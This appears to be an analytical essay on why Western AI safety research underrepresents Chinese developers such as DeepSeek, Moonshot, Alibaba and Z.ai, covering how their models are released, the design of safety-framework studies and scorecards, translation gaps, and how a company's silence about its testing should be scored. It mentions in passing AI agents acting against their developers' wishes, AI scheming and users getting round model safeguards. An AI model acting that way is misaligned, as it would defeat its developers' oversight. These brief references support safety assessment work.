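# Why Western Analyses of Frontier AI Leave Out China, and Why Chinese AI Is Hard to Observe from Outside

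## Chinese AI developers and what outsiders try to find out about them

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, yet much Western research on AI safety leaves them out or has little evidence about them. The omission matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 and had slipped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The size of the remaining American lead is disputed.

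Chinese AI companies come up often in political debate because officials in Washington treat them as the rivals against which to measure American progress. Outsiders know much less about how these companies test their models and what they withhold.

### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models. Seven companies matter most here, and they have different kinds of owners.

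Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models, and still owned 67.4% of it in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The company first took outside money in June 2026. Investors reportedly had to accept shares in a partnership without voting rights, and only a state AI investment fund got a direct stake with a vote. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes these terms to unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm them.

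Moonshot AI is also a young private company. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor, co-founded it in 2023, and by July 2026 it was preparing to list in Hong Kong, according to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua. Share-price news beside 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) suggests that it has since gone public. MiniMax, another start-up, trades in Hong Kong.

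The other three are large technology groups. Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing) and Tencent (games and the messaging service WeChat) are publicly traded, and both have invested in their competitors Moonshot and Z.ai. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is privately held. Its AI research division, Seed, reports directly to the chief executive and to the founder, Zhang Yiming, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*).

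What an outsider can learn about a model depends heavily on how its developer releases it. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A laboratory in London or Washington can therefore run whatever tests it likes on the model without asking the developer. Many people call such models "open source", though strictly that would also require the training data and code, which developers seldom share. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all.

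Chinese companies have a reputation for openness that was about half deserved in early December 2026. DeepSeek's V4 is open-weight, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) noted, and so is Moonshot's current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent published the weights of its flagship, Hy4, on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Alibaba kept its best model closed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that only smaller versions of Qwen4-Max would be open. ByteDance released the weights of several models in 2025, including Seed-OSS and Ouro, but it sells access to its main Doubao models through its cloud business.

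Z.ai and MiniMax are harder to classify as open or closed. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026 without weights and promised to release them once it had finished hardening the model against misuse. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* pointed out that the company had set no date. MiniMax launched its M4 model in the first days of December and said it planned to open the weights, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* in the state newspaper Global Times.

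It is unclear whether this amounts to a retreat from openness. Thorbecke argued in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* (April 2026) that Alibaba's turn towards closed models did not represent the wider Chinese industry, since smaller companies gain attention and users by giving models away. Z.ai's delay is weak evidence of a retreat, because the company made a similar promise about its previous model, GLM-5.3, and kept it after two weeks, though with a stricter licence. The search company Baidu, which had long championed closed models, opened some of its flagship models in June 2025.

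### The surprise of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Anyone could download it. It came close to the best American systems on mathematics and reasoning, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained its models cheaply. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lost more market value in one day than any company had before in the history of the US stock market.

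Trump spoke of a wake-up call. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the American intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies and organisations, had been "caught off guard". Six months later, in Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, he said that the agencies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low".

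People in the wider American discussion of AI had missed DeepSeek's early development, even though information about it was public. The company had released one notable model in May 2024 and another, V3, on 26 December, less than four weeks before R1. A WeChat post in the summer of 2022 had described High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to an Associated Press profile carried by América TeVé, *El creador de DeepSeek inició como emprendedor de fondos de cobertura*. Liang had told the Chinese technology outlet Waves in a 2023 interview why the company thought itself a good candidate to build advanced AI, and he spoke to Waves again before R1 appeared. Meinhardt and colleagues write that "keen analysts" had followed the company's early development and that AI scientists around the world knew some of its methods.

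One veteran of the Chinese technology industry went further in the World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, saying it was surprising that people were surprised, given China's engineering graduates, computing infrastructure and decade of state planning. This is partly hindsight. Those strengths were a reason to expect a strong model from some Chinese company, but not from DeepSeek in particular. Its parent was a hedge fund and, as far as the Stanford survey could establish, it had little or no direct state support.

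Warner complained that American agencies had few sources inside Chinese companies. But most of the clues to R1 were in technical reports, the Chinese press and social media, where an analyst who read Chinese could have found them without a secret source. Better espionage might reveal unpublished work, but analysts would still need to pay attention to what the companies publish.

Such oversights still happen. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) observed that Chinese releases tend "to emerge out of nowhere". Gul's most curious example was Meituan, a food-delivery company said to have entered the field in June 2026 with a model called LongCat 2.0. But the ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues printed in December 2025 already included an earlier LongCat model from Meituan, level with several of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

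### Five things outsiders want to know

Analysts outside China want to know how capable the released models are, what the companies have but have not released, how much computing power they have, what safety work they do, and what the Chinese state and military intend. Released models are the easiest to study, and the state's intentions are probably the hardest. Unreleased models are harder to study than computing power or safety work because they leave fewer traces.

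Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, and testers can usually query a closed one through a paid service. Even so, many published comparisons rely on scores that developers report for their own models. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that many leading models performed differently from their reported scores when it checked them. Popular rankings can also be gamed.

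Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common, but on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it aggressively and maliciously to extract capabilities from American models. Beijing rejected the accusation as unfounded. Distillation also makes scores harder for analysts to interpret, because a good score may reflect ability gained from another model as well as the company's own research. Even the company may struggle to separate the two. Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed, gave this as a reason for avoiding distillation, saying that once a team adds large amounts of distilled data late in training, it can no longer judge the quality of its earlier work. 邓 and 张 (2026) reported the remarks in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, which covers the first systematic public account that Seed's management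 had given of its approach.

Computing power is physical and expensive, which makes it hard to conceal completely. Companies announce data centres, investors hear about budgets, and developers often mention chips in their technical reports. ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that 邓 and 张 cite. MiniMax has described in detail how M4 runs on Huawei's processors. But this information does not reveal the total amount of computing power. Some companies reportedly obtained chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and a budget does not show how much of the hardware went into training any one model.

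Outsiders can see a company's safety work where the company chooses to describe it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Outsiders can run such evaluations themselves on an open-weight model, but they cannot see which tests the developer ran before release or which findings it decided not to publish.

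Outsiders now have more to read about Chinese models than they used to. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November 2026 that it had filtered material on writing exploits and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers, and that Moonshot had limited its newest model's offensive cyber abilities a month earlier. These are the companies' own descriptions, but both companies have published their models' weights, so outsiders can check how the finished models behave.

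Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) gave a reported size for ByteDance's planned model in August, but in December Zhu said only that the next model would be significantly larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size class, which does not rule out a stronger model in-house. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that it was "quite possible" that China had very good models in private, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise, but he offered no evidence that such models exist. The available direct testimony points the other way, at least for ByteDance, which Zhu conceded still trailed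 OpenAI and Anthropic by a clear margin. A company has little to gain from inventing such an admission, but this one covers only ByteDance, not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The Chinese state's declared aims are easy to find. It published a national AI plan in 2017 and an action plan for global AI governance in 2025. Use by civilian officials is also partly visible. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had reportedly built DeepSeek's models into their systems. Military and intelligence use is harder to see. In 2025 Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think-tank, spoke of "a huge gap in our understanding" of how far China had gone in using DeepSeek for such purposes. The state's intentions can also change before published documents reflect the change. From late 2020 Beijing cracked down on technology companies it had previously encouraged, and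 Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious accident or security threat could bring similar constraints on open-weight AI.

### Three ways to leave a company out

Analyses of frontier AI omit Chinese developers in three different ways, and each needs a different remedy.

In the simplest case, a study leaves Chinese companies out of its sample. For example, it might examine the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and report what "AI developers" do. The findings may be sound for those three, but readers can be misled if they apply them to the whole industry. The authors could prevent this by adding companies or narrowing the claim.

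In other cases, an analysis includes the company but has no evidence about it. The Stanford survey's table of four Chinese model families suggests how this can happen. It lists a 12-page safety report for DeepSeek's R1 and a section on safety evaluations for Moonshot's Kimi K2. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, it lists technical reports with detailed benchmark results but mentions no safety section. Anyone scoring the four companies on safety testing would have to enter something for Alibaba and Z.ai, without being able to tell whether a company ran no tests or ran them and published nothing. Adding more companies to the table would not solve this problem without more evidence.

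Finally, a company may appear only as a competitor. Gul writes that most debates about AI capabilities are about whether American companies are still ahead and how long China might need to catch up. The Axios article, which is typical, opens with GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that had just impressed Silicon Valley, then discusses how fast China is closing the gap and what its hackers and generals might do with the technology. It does not cover whether Z.ai had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. In this case, there may well be evidence that nobody has asked for.

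Outsiders easily fill gaps in their knowledge of Chinese AI with guesses. After describing what Americans don't know, Reiner added that the Chinese "probably don't have similar guardrails like we have" on their models, and might therefore get better insights from them sooner. This was a guess about safety practice, used as an argument about who would win. It may be right about military systems, and what Tencent and Moonshot have since said about their public models does not settle the question.

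## How comparisons of AI developers leave Chinese companies out

A study can exclude every Chinese company without any rule about nationality if researchers choose reasonable selection criteria that no Chinese company meets. A study of safety frameworks by the French non-profit SaferAI is a good example because the researchers explained how they chose their sample.

### Twelve safety frameworks, none of them Chinese

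Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would reach 54%.

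The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. None is Chinese, and most are American. Cohere is Canadian, Naver is South Korean, G42 is Emirati, and Google DeepMind is American-owned but based in London.

The Chinese companies were excluded in two steps. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Only three of the twenty were Chinese: the start-ups Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had not signed, so they were excluded from the start. Stelling and colleagues then kept only the signatories that had published a framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories had.

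The researchers also decided to grade only frameworks. An earlier version of their study, from 2024, drew on all public documents, including the reports companies issue with each model. They stopped doing this because some companies publish far more than others, and because a report on one model does not commit the company to doing the same for the next. They applied the new rule strictly to Western companies too, so Anthropic gets no credit for a practice it described in 2022 unless its current framework includes it. But the rule also means a document such as DeepSeek's safety report on R1 could not have brought the company back into the study.

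All of these decisions are defensible, and none was aimed at China. The French company Mistral and the American company Inflection also signed at Seoul, published no framework and dropped out. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that tests AI models, identifies six signatories without a framework and puts IBM and Samsung in a separate group because they had published something narrower, making eight of the twenty in total. If nationality were irrelevant, the chance that all three Chinese signatories would be among those eight would be about one in twenty. This hints at a real difference, though three companies are too few to establish one.

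Stelling and colleagues name the missing companies in a footnote, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Readers who skip the footnote could still be misled, because the main text describes some weaknesses as "industry-wide". The omission leaves readers without any information about the five Chinese companies in the footnote, but it has little effect on the headline figure. If all five had scored zero, the median would have fallen from 18% to 16%.

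Other researchers work from the same twelve companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares their policies without scoring them. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an intergovernmental review, puts the number of companies with frameworks at "at least 12". Two prominent scientists from Tsinghua University were among the review's senior advisers, but the count included no Chinese companies because none had published a framework.

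*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, describes the same imbalance across the research literature. It says that earlier work on such policies "focused predominantly on Western companies and regulatory contexts", and that specialists on Chinese AI regulation had paid little attention to whether China could use such policies. Researchers make this kind of claim to show that their own work is new, and the paper does not support it with a count of publications. It also cites exceptions, such as a comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in their original languages. But the four other studies and counts described above fit the paper's description, apart from the South Korean and Emirati companies.

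Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, want Chinese regulators to make safety frameworks compulsory. They argue that the frameworks would fit into prevention and early warning, the first two phases of China's existing system for handling emergencies. If regulators agreed and also required companies to publish their frameworks, Chinese developers would begin to pass SaferAI's test.

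### Laws, pledges, access and language

Western laws are starting to affect which documents are available for researchers to compare. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice for general-purpose models must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The European duties depend on where a company sells its models, so they can apply to a Chinese developer, but the public can't necessarily read what is sent to the AI Office. China has its own requirements, including security assessments before a public service launches, which a study designed around California's requirements would miss.

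Comparisons based on voluntary pledges also tend to leave Chinese companies out. In 2025 Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues checked how well 16 companies had kept promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. None of the 16 was Chinese, and it seems unlikely that the White House would have invited a Chinese company. But Zhang and colleagues report that in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Researchers could check these commitments in much the same way.

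Some research is impossible without a company's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents inside a developer acting against the developer's wishes. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses AI internally, so the report could cover only companies that agreed to give METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. No Chinese developer did, and translating more documents would not have changed that.

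Trackers that rely on public information are freer to choose which companies they cover. AI Lab Watch (2025), one of the best known, is run by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. In July 2025 its scorecard covered seven companies, including DeepSeek but not Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. DeepSeek, the only Chinese company, came last with 1%, behind Microsoft and xAI with 3% each and Anthropic with 27%. It scored zero in five of the seven categories. It earned 8% for contributing to safety research, where xAI scored zero, and 2% for preparing against models that scheme, the same as OpenAI.

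DeepSeek's zeros mean that Stein-Perlman found nothing public that deserved credit. Because DeepSeek publishes partly in Chinese, the reliability of that finding depends on how thoroughly he searched Chinese sources. He acknowledges that many of his scores are judgement calls.

### Studies that kept Chinese companies in

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a comparison can do better at including Chinese developers. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. An agent had to be publicly available, general-purpose and able to act with some independence. It also had to meet at least one test of importance: it attracted enough internet searches, its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer had signed a recognised set of safety commitments. Both the Chinese commitments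 of December 2024 and those made at Seoul counted.

They also had two experts on the Chinese industry check the list of candidates for gaps. Yawen Duan of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, led the research on the Chinese agents. Two native Mandarin speakers reviewed the search for safety frameworks, including any written only in Mandarin.

Five of the 30 agents came from developers incorporated in China, and 21 came from American developers. Only one of the five Chinese developers, Z.ai, had a documented safety framework, while half of all agents in the index had one. Staufer and colleagues warn that the Chinese developers may comply without documenting it publicly. Their tables use "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that there was nothing. The Chinese share is a poor basis for claims about the country's whole industry because,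 with only five agents, one more company publishing a framework would raise it by 20 percentage points.

Z.ai's result seems to conflict with SaferAI and METR, which both list the company as having published no framework. The studies probably define a framework differently. SaferAI looked for the document promised at Seoul, which says how a company will handle catastrophic risks, while Staufer and colleagues counted broader safety and trust policies, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Reading only one of these two studies would give the wrong idea of what Z.ai has or hasn't done.

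Whether a company counts as Chinese also depends on the definition used. The index counts Manus, an agent from a start-up with Chinese founders, as a Cayman Islands product because the company is incorporated there. Manus tied with Moonshot for the least public safety information, with material in only one of eight categories.

Researchers at Stanford used another method to include Chinese companies. For an index of how open developers are about their models, they invited companies to report on themselves, and seven did. The researchers then wrote reports for six others, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Without those reports, the index would have included no Chinese companies. The six also included Anthropic and xAI, so Chinese companies were not the only ones that didn't report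 on themselves.

### Who reads whom

Staufer and colleagues needed Chinese speakers because information about AI moves much more easily from English into Chinese than the other way. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, wrote in 2019 that Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western reports within a day or two, while few people were doing the same for English readers. He attributed the Chinese outlets' speed to the country's large and fiercely competitive technology press.

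Ding thought the main result of not reading Chinese sources was that Westerners overrated Chinese AI. His example was Tencent, which Western headlines had presented as a giant of the field. The investor Li Guofei had interviewed insiders and published an essay in Chinese describing customer data scattered among rival departments and very few engineers working full-time on algorithms. In 2025 Western observers made the opposite mistake and were surprised by DeepSeek, so people who can't read the sources may guess too low as well as too high.

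Jeffrey Ding began translating Chinese writing on AI after he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy, written by Tencent and a government-affiliated institute, that few Western analysts seemed to have read. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast from about 2021, he said that this gap was closing a little. News outlets were hiring people who read Chinese, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was publishing long translated extracts, though he said none of this matched the scale of translation into Chinese. Ding acknowledged that his own role depends on this imbalance, but his host, Michael Chui, had also noticed it. Chinese versions of McKinsey's English articles appeared on the social network Weibo well before McKinsey could produce its own.

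More recently, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, which its author collected while on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A popular Chinese WeChat account summarised one of the essays, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after it came out. Coverage of Amodei's essay and of the scenario "AI 2027" probably reached more than a million readers each. About 85% of the sources reported the essays neutrally.

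These readers received an incomplete account of the essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial outlet translated almost all of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The author attributes these omissions mostly to self-censorship by editors and contributors. As a result, Chinese readers know Western arguments about losing control of AI better than they know the same writers' views of the Chinese government.

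Neither Ding nor the AI Frontiers author measured how much information flows in each direction, so nobody can quantify the asymmetry. Individual cases suggest how slowly information from China can reach English readers. In July 2025, a Chinese government-affiliated institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety and security, and it described the tests in a report that November. Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, translated the report in 2026 in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Even then, English readers could not tell which models had done badly, because the institute had anonymized most of the results.

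The language barrier is a weaker excuse than it used to be. Concordia AI publishes an English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and in 2026 it issued an English report on the state of the field. Machine translation is cheap, though researchers still need to know which documents exist and how much weight they carry in China. Public awareness of Chinese AI has also grown. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that most people who loosely followed AI could name no Chinese laboratory at the start of 2025, and that by November DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were becoming household names.

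### Money, expertise and politics

There is little direct evidence about why Western safety groups have not built up more knowledge of China. One likely reason is that so few people do this work. In May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a second website in AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard* and called it "approximately the only analysis" he knew of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. A field that consists mostly of one person's side project will have gaps. Ding paid for his newsletter partly with readers' donations. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation to grade twelve companies, using only public documents. To do the same for Chinese developers, a group would need people who know risk management and also read Chinese well.

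Personal contact can matter as much as money. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%. The researchers disclose SaferAI's help. METR offers advice to any frontier developer that wants to write a framework, and its offer does not exclude Chinese companies.

Contact with a Chinese company can also carry a political risk. In June 2026 the US government put off a decision to place DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms on a trade blacklist, according to OECD's *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Despite Security Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Officials suspected the firms of supporting China's military and of trying to get American AI technology illicitly. An American evaluator might well hesitate to begin a long project with one of these firms. This could help to explain why no Chinese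 company appears in a study like METR's, which depends on working closely with company staff. It does not explain gaps in trackers that use public documents, because a blacklist does not stop anyone from reading a company's papers.

### The case for leaving China out

The most capable models have been American, so any new and dangerous ability will probably appear first at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. That is a good reason for a small group of researchers to watch such companies, and for METR to start with the ones it chose. It is not a good defence of a sample like SaferAI's, which includes Cohere, Magic and Naver because they published a document, although their models are no stronger than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

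A company's lag in AI capabilities is also less reassuring when anyone can download its models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that developers cannot control what others do with the weights after release. A researcher studying what criminals can do with AI should be at least as interested in a strong open-weight model as in a slightly stronger closed model with filters.

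Western researchers can also argue that they should study the companies they can influence. Stelling and colleagues expect public grading to work partly through reputation, since companies care what regulators and potential employees think of them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A researcher in Paris or Berkeley has little such influence over a company in Hangzhou. The Seoul pledge supports this view, since three Chinese companies signed it and none followed through.

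On the other hand, Chinese engineers and officials may well read what Western researchers write about them. The AI Frontiers article suggests that Chinese technology commentators could carry Western ideas to regulators and to staff at the leading companies. That is plausible, but the study shows only that people read the essays, not that any company changed its behaviour. A better reason to include Chinese companies is that developers are not the only audience. Stelling and colleagues also want to help the businesses that build products on these models and may inherit the risks. A European firm choosing between Qwen and an American model needs to know about both, even if Alibaba ignores its grade.

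It is reasonable to refuse to rank companies on poor evidence. If researchers give a company zero because they could not find or read its documents, they may unfairly damage its reputation and mislead their readers. Even research that sets out to include China can have unreliable evidence. Al-Maamari (2025) compared rules in four jurisdictions in *Between Innovation and Oversight* and conceded that translations of the Chinese documents may have lost legal and cultural nuances.

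But evidence is also poor for companies outside China. The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, most of them American, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. They still included the agents with the most gaps. Researchers can list a company, write "none found" and leave it out of the averages, so that readers know the company exists and that outsiders don't have the information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) does something similar in its safety index, which lists "No safety framework publicly found" for three companies.

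## What Chinese developers disclose about safety, and how silence is scored

Anyone who grades AI companies has to decide how to treat a company that publishes nothing about its safety tests. The choice affects Chinese developers most, because they publish much less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American companies do.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) on the same scale as six Western ones. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year.

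Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most of the evidence came from public documents, but the staff also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

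| Company | Overall score | Answered survey | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | D- | F | D |
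| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the six Western ones 1.54, but the Western scores vary widely. The French company Mistral came last, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. That is fair, but no Chinese company scored close to the top three.

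The gap is widest where grades depend on what companies write about themselves. In risk assessment, all three Chinese companies got an F and the three leaders got a C+. Grades for current harms depend more on things outsiders can observe, such as benchmark results and reported incidents. In that category, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. The Chinese companies' grades may be slightly too high relative to the American ones, because reviewers marked American companies down over lawsuits and press investigations, and the institute's staff may be less likely to hear about similar failings in China.

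Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and some of its answers reflected poorly on it. It said it had commissioned no independent tests of its model before release and had published no safety framework. Its safety team had more than ten technical staff and worked on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round the model's safeguards. It had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but said it had not published the plan because the field was changing so fast. More reassuringly, Z.ai said it could withdraw a model version worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year and kept a round-the-clock duty roster. The institute cannot check such statements and assumes they are true.

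Answering the survey seems to have done almost nothing for Z.ai's score, which was only 0.01 higher than that of Alibaba, which had not replied. Both got an F for risk assessment, although reviewers knew that Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests and could only guess about Alibaba. For governance, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba a D-, even though reviewers cited a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba and none at Z.ai. A company that cared only about its grade would have little reason to answer the next survey.

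The evidence sheets gave the reviewers little information. The entries for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 all read "Not Mentioned" under biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. The only number for Z.ai's GLM-5 is a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The staff noted the score but set it aside as unrelated to risk assessment.

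Yet Anthropic's entry lists CyberGym among its tests of cyber risk. Anthropic used the result, with other tests, to reach a published judgement about how dangerous its model was, while Z.ai reported a benchmark score. The institute was right to give Anthropic more credit for its process, but the 43.2% is still evidence of what GLM-5 could do for a hacker.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. To reduce the risk of bias, its staff gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. They wanted reviewers to judge Chinese companies within the system those companies work in, and not to assume, as an American or European reviewer might, that a responsible company always publishes its own policies. The staff could not settle whether companies are more likely to keep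 their own voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China.

Reviewers can learn from the summary why a Chinese company has no published framework, but not what the company does in private. The index gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word: publish a framework, do safety research beyond what regulators ask for, and set up a whistleblowing policy. The advice may be sound for all three, but the identical wording suggests that the reviewers knew too little about the companies to say how they differ.

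### What silence is evidence of

A company's silence is weaker evidence that it ran no safety tests if companies often leave their tests unpublished. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large this effect can be. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's behavior.

Suppose 30 of 100 labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. In a country where 90% of testers publish their results, 27 labs publish and 3 stay silent. The 70 labs that ran no tests have nothing to publish, so 73 labs are silent in total. Only 3 of those 73, about 4%, ran tests.

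Now suppose that in the second country only 20% of testers publish. Six labs publish, and the other 24 testers stay silent, as do the same 70 labs that ran no tests. Of the 94 silent labs, 24 (about 26%) ran tests. A silent lab in the second country is six times as likely to have run tests as one in the first, although labs in the two countries are equally diligent.

In general, if *p* is the share of labs that test and *d* is the share of testers that publish, then

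P(tests | silent) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *d* is zero, meaning that nobody publishes, the result is *p*, and silence leaves the reader's earlier estimate unchanged. Silence never makes testing more likely, and even at 26%, a silent lab has probably not tested. Pointing to different customs can therefore show that an F is less certain than it looks, but defenders of Chinese companies need other evidence to show that the companies deserve a better grade.

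The two answers also depend on the share of labs assumed to run tests. If that share is 60%, they rise from 4% and 26% to 13% and 55%. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same blank entry if one thinks Chinese engineers routinely test for dangerous capabilities and the other thinks they hardly ever do.

In the index, every Western company except Mistral, five of the six, published at least some results of dangerous-capability evaluations for the models the institute examined. Among the Western companies that run such tests, the publication rate is 83% if Mistral tests privately and 100% if it doesn't test, so Mistral's silence is fairly strong evidence that it does not test. Nobody can work out a rate for the three Chinese companies, because none of them published such an evaluation and outsiders don't know how many ran one.

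This model assumes that test results don't affect whether labs publish them. But a company that has found something alarming has an extra reason to keep quiet, so one that publishes nothing might have run the tests and found a worrying result.

An F for an unpublished testing programme is fair as a measure of how much reason the public has to trust a company, because outsiders can't rely on tests they have never heard of. It is much less reliable as an estimate of what the company does internally. The index combines these two uses. Although it has a separate domain for information sharing, a company that doesn't disclose its practices also loses marks for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

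### What the state requires, and who sees it

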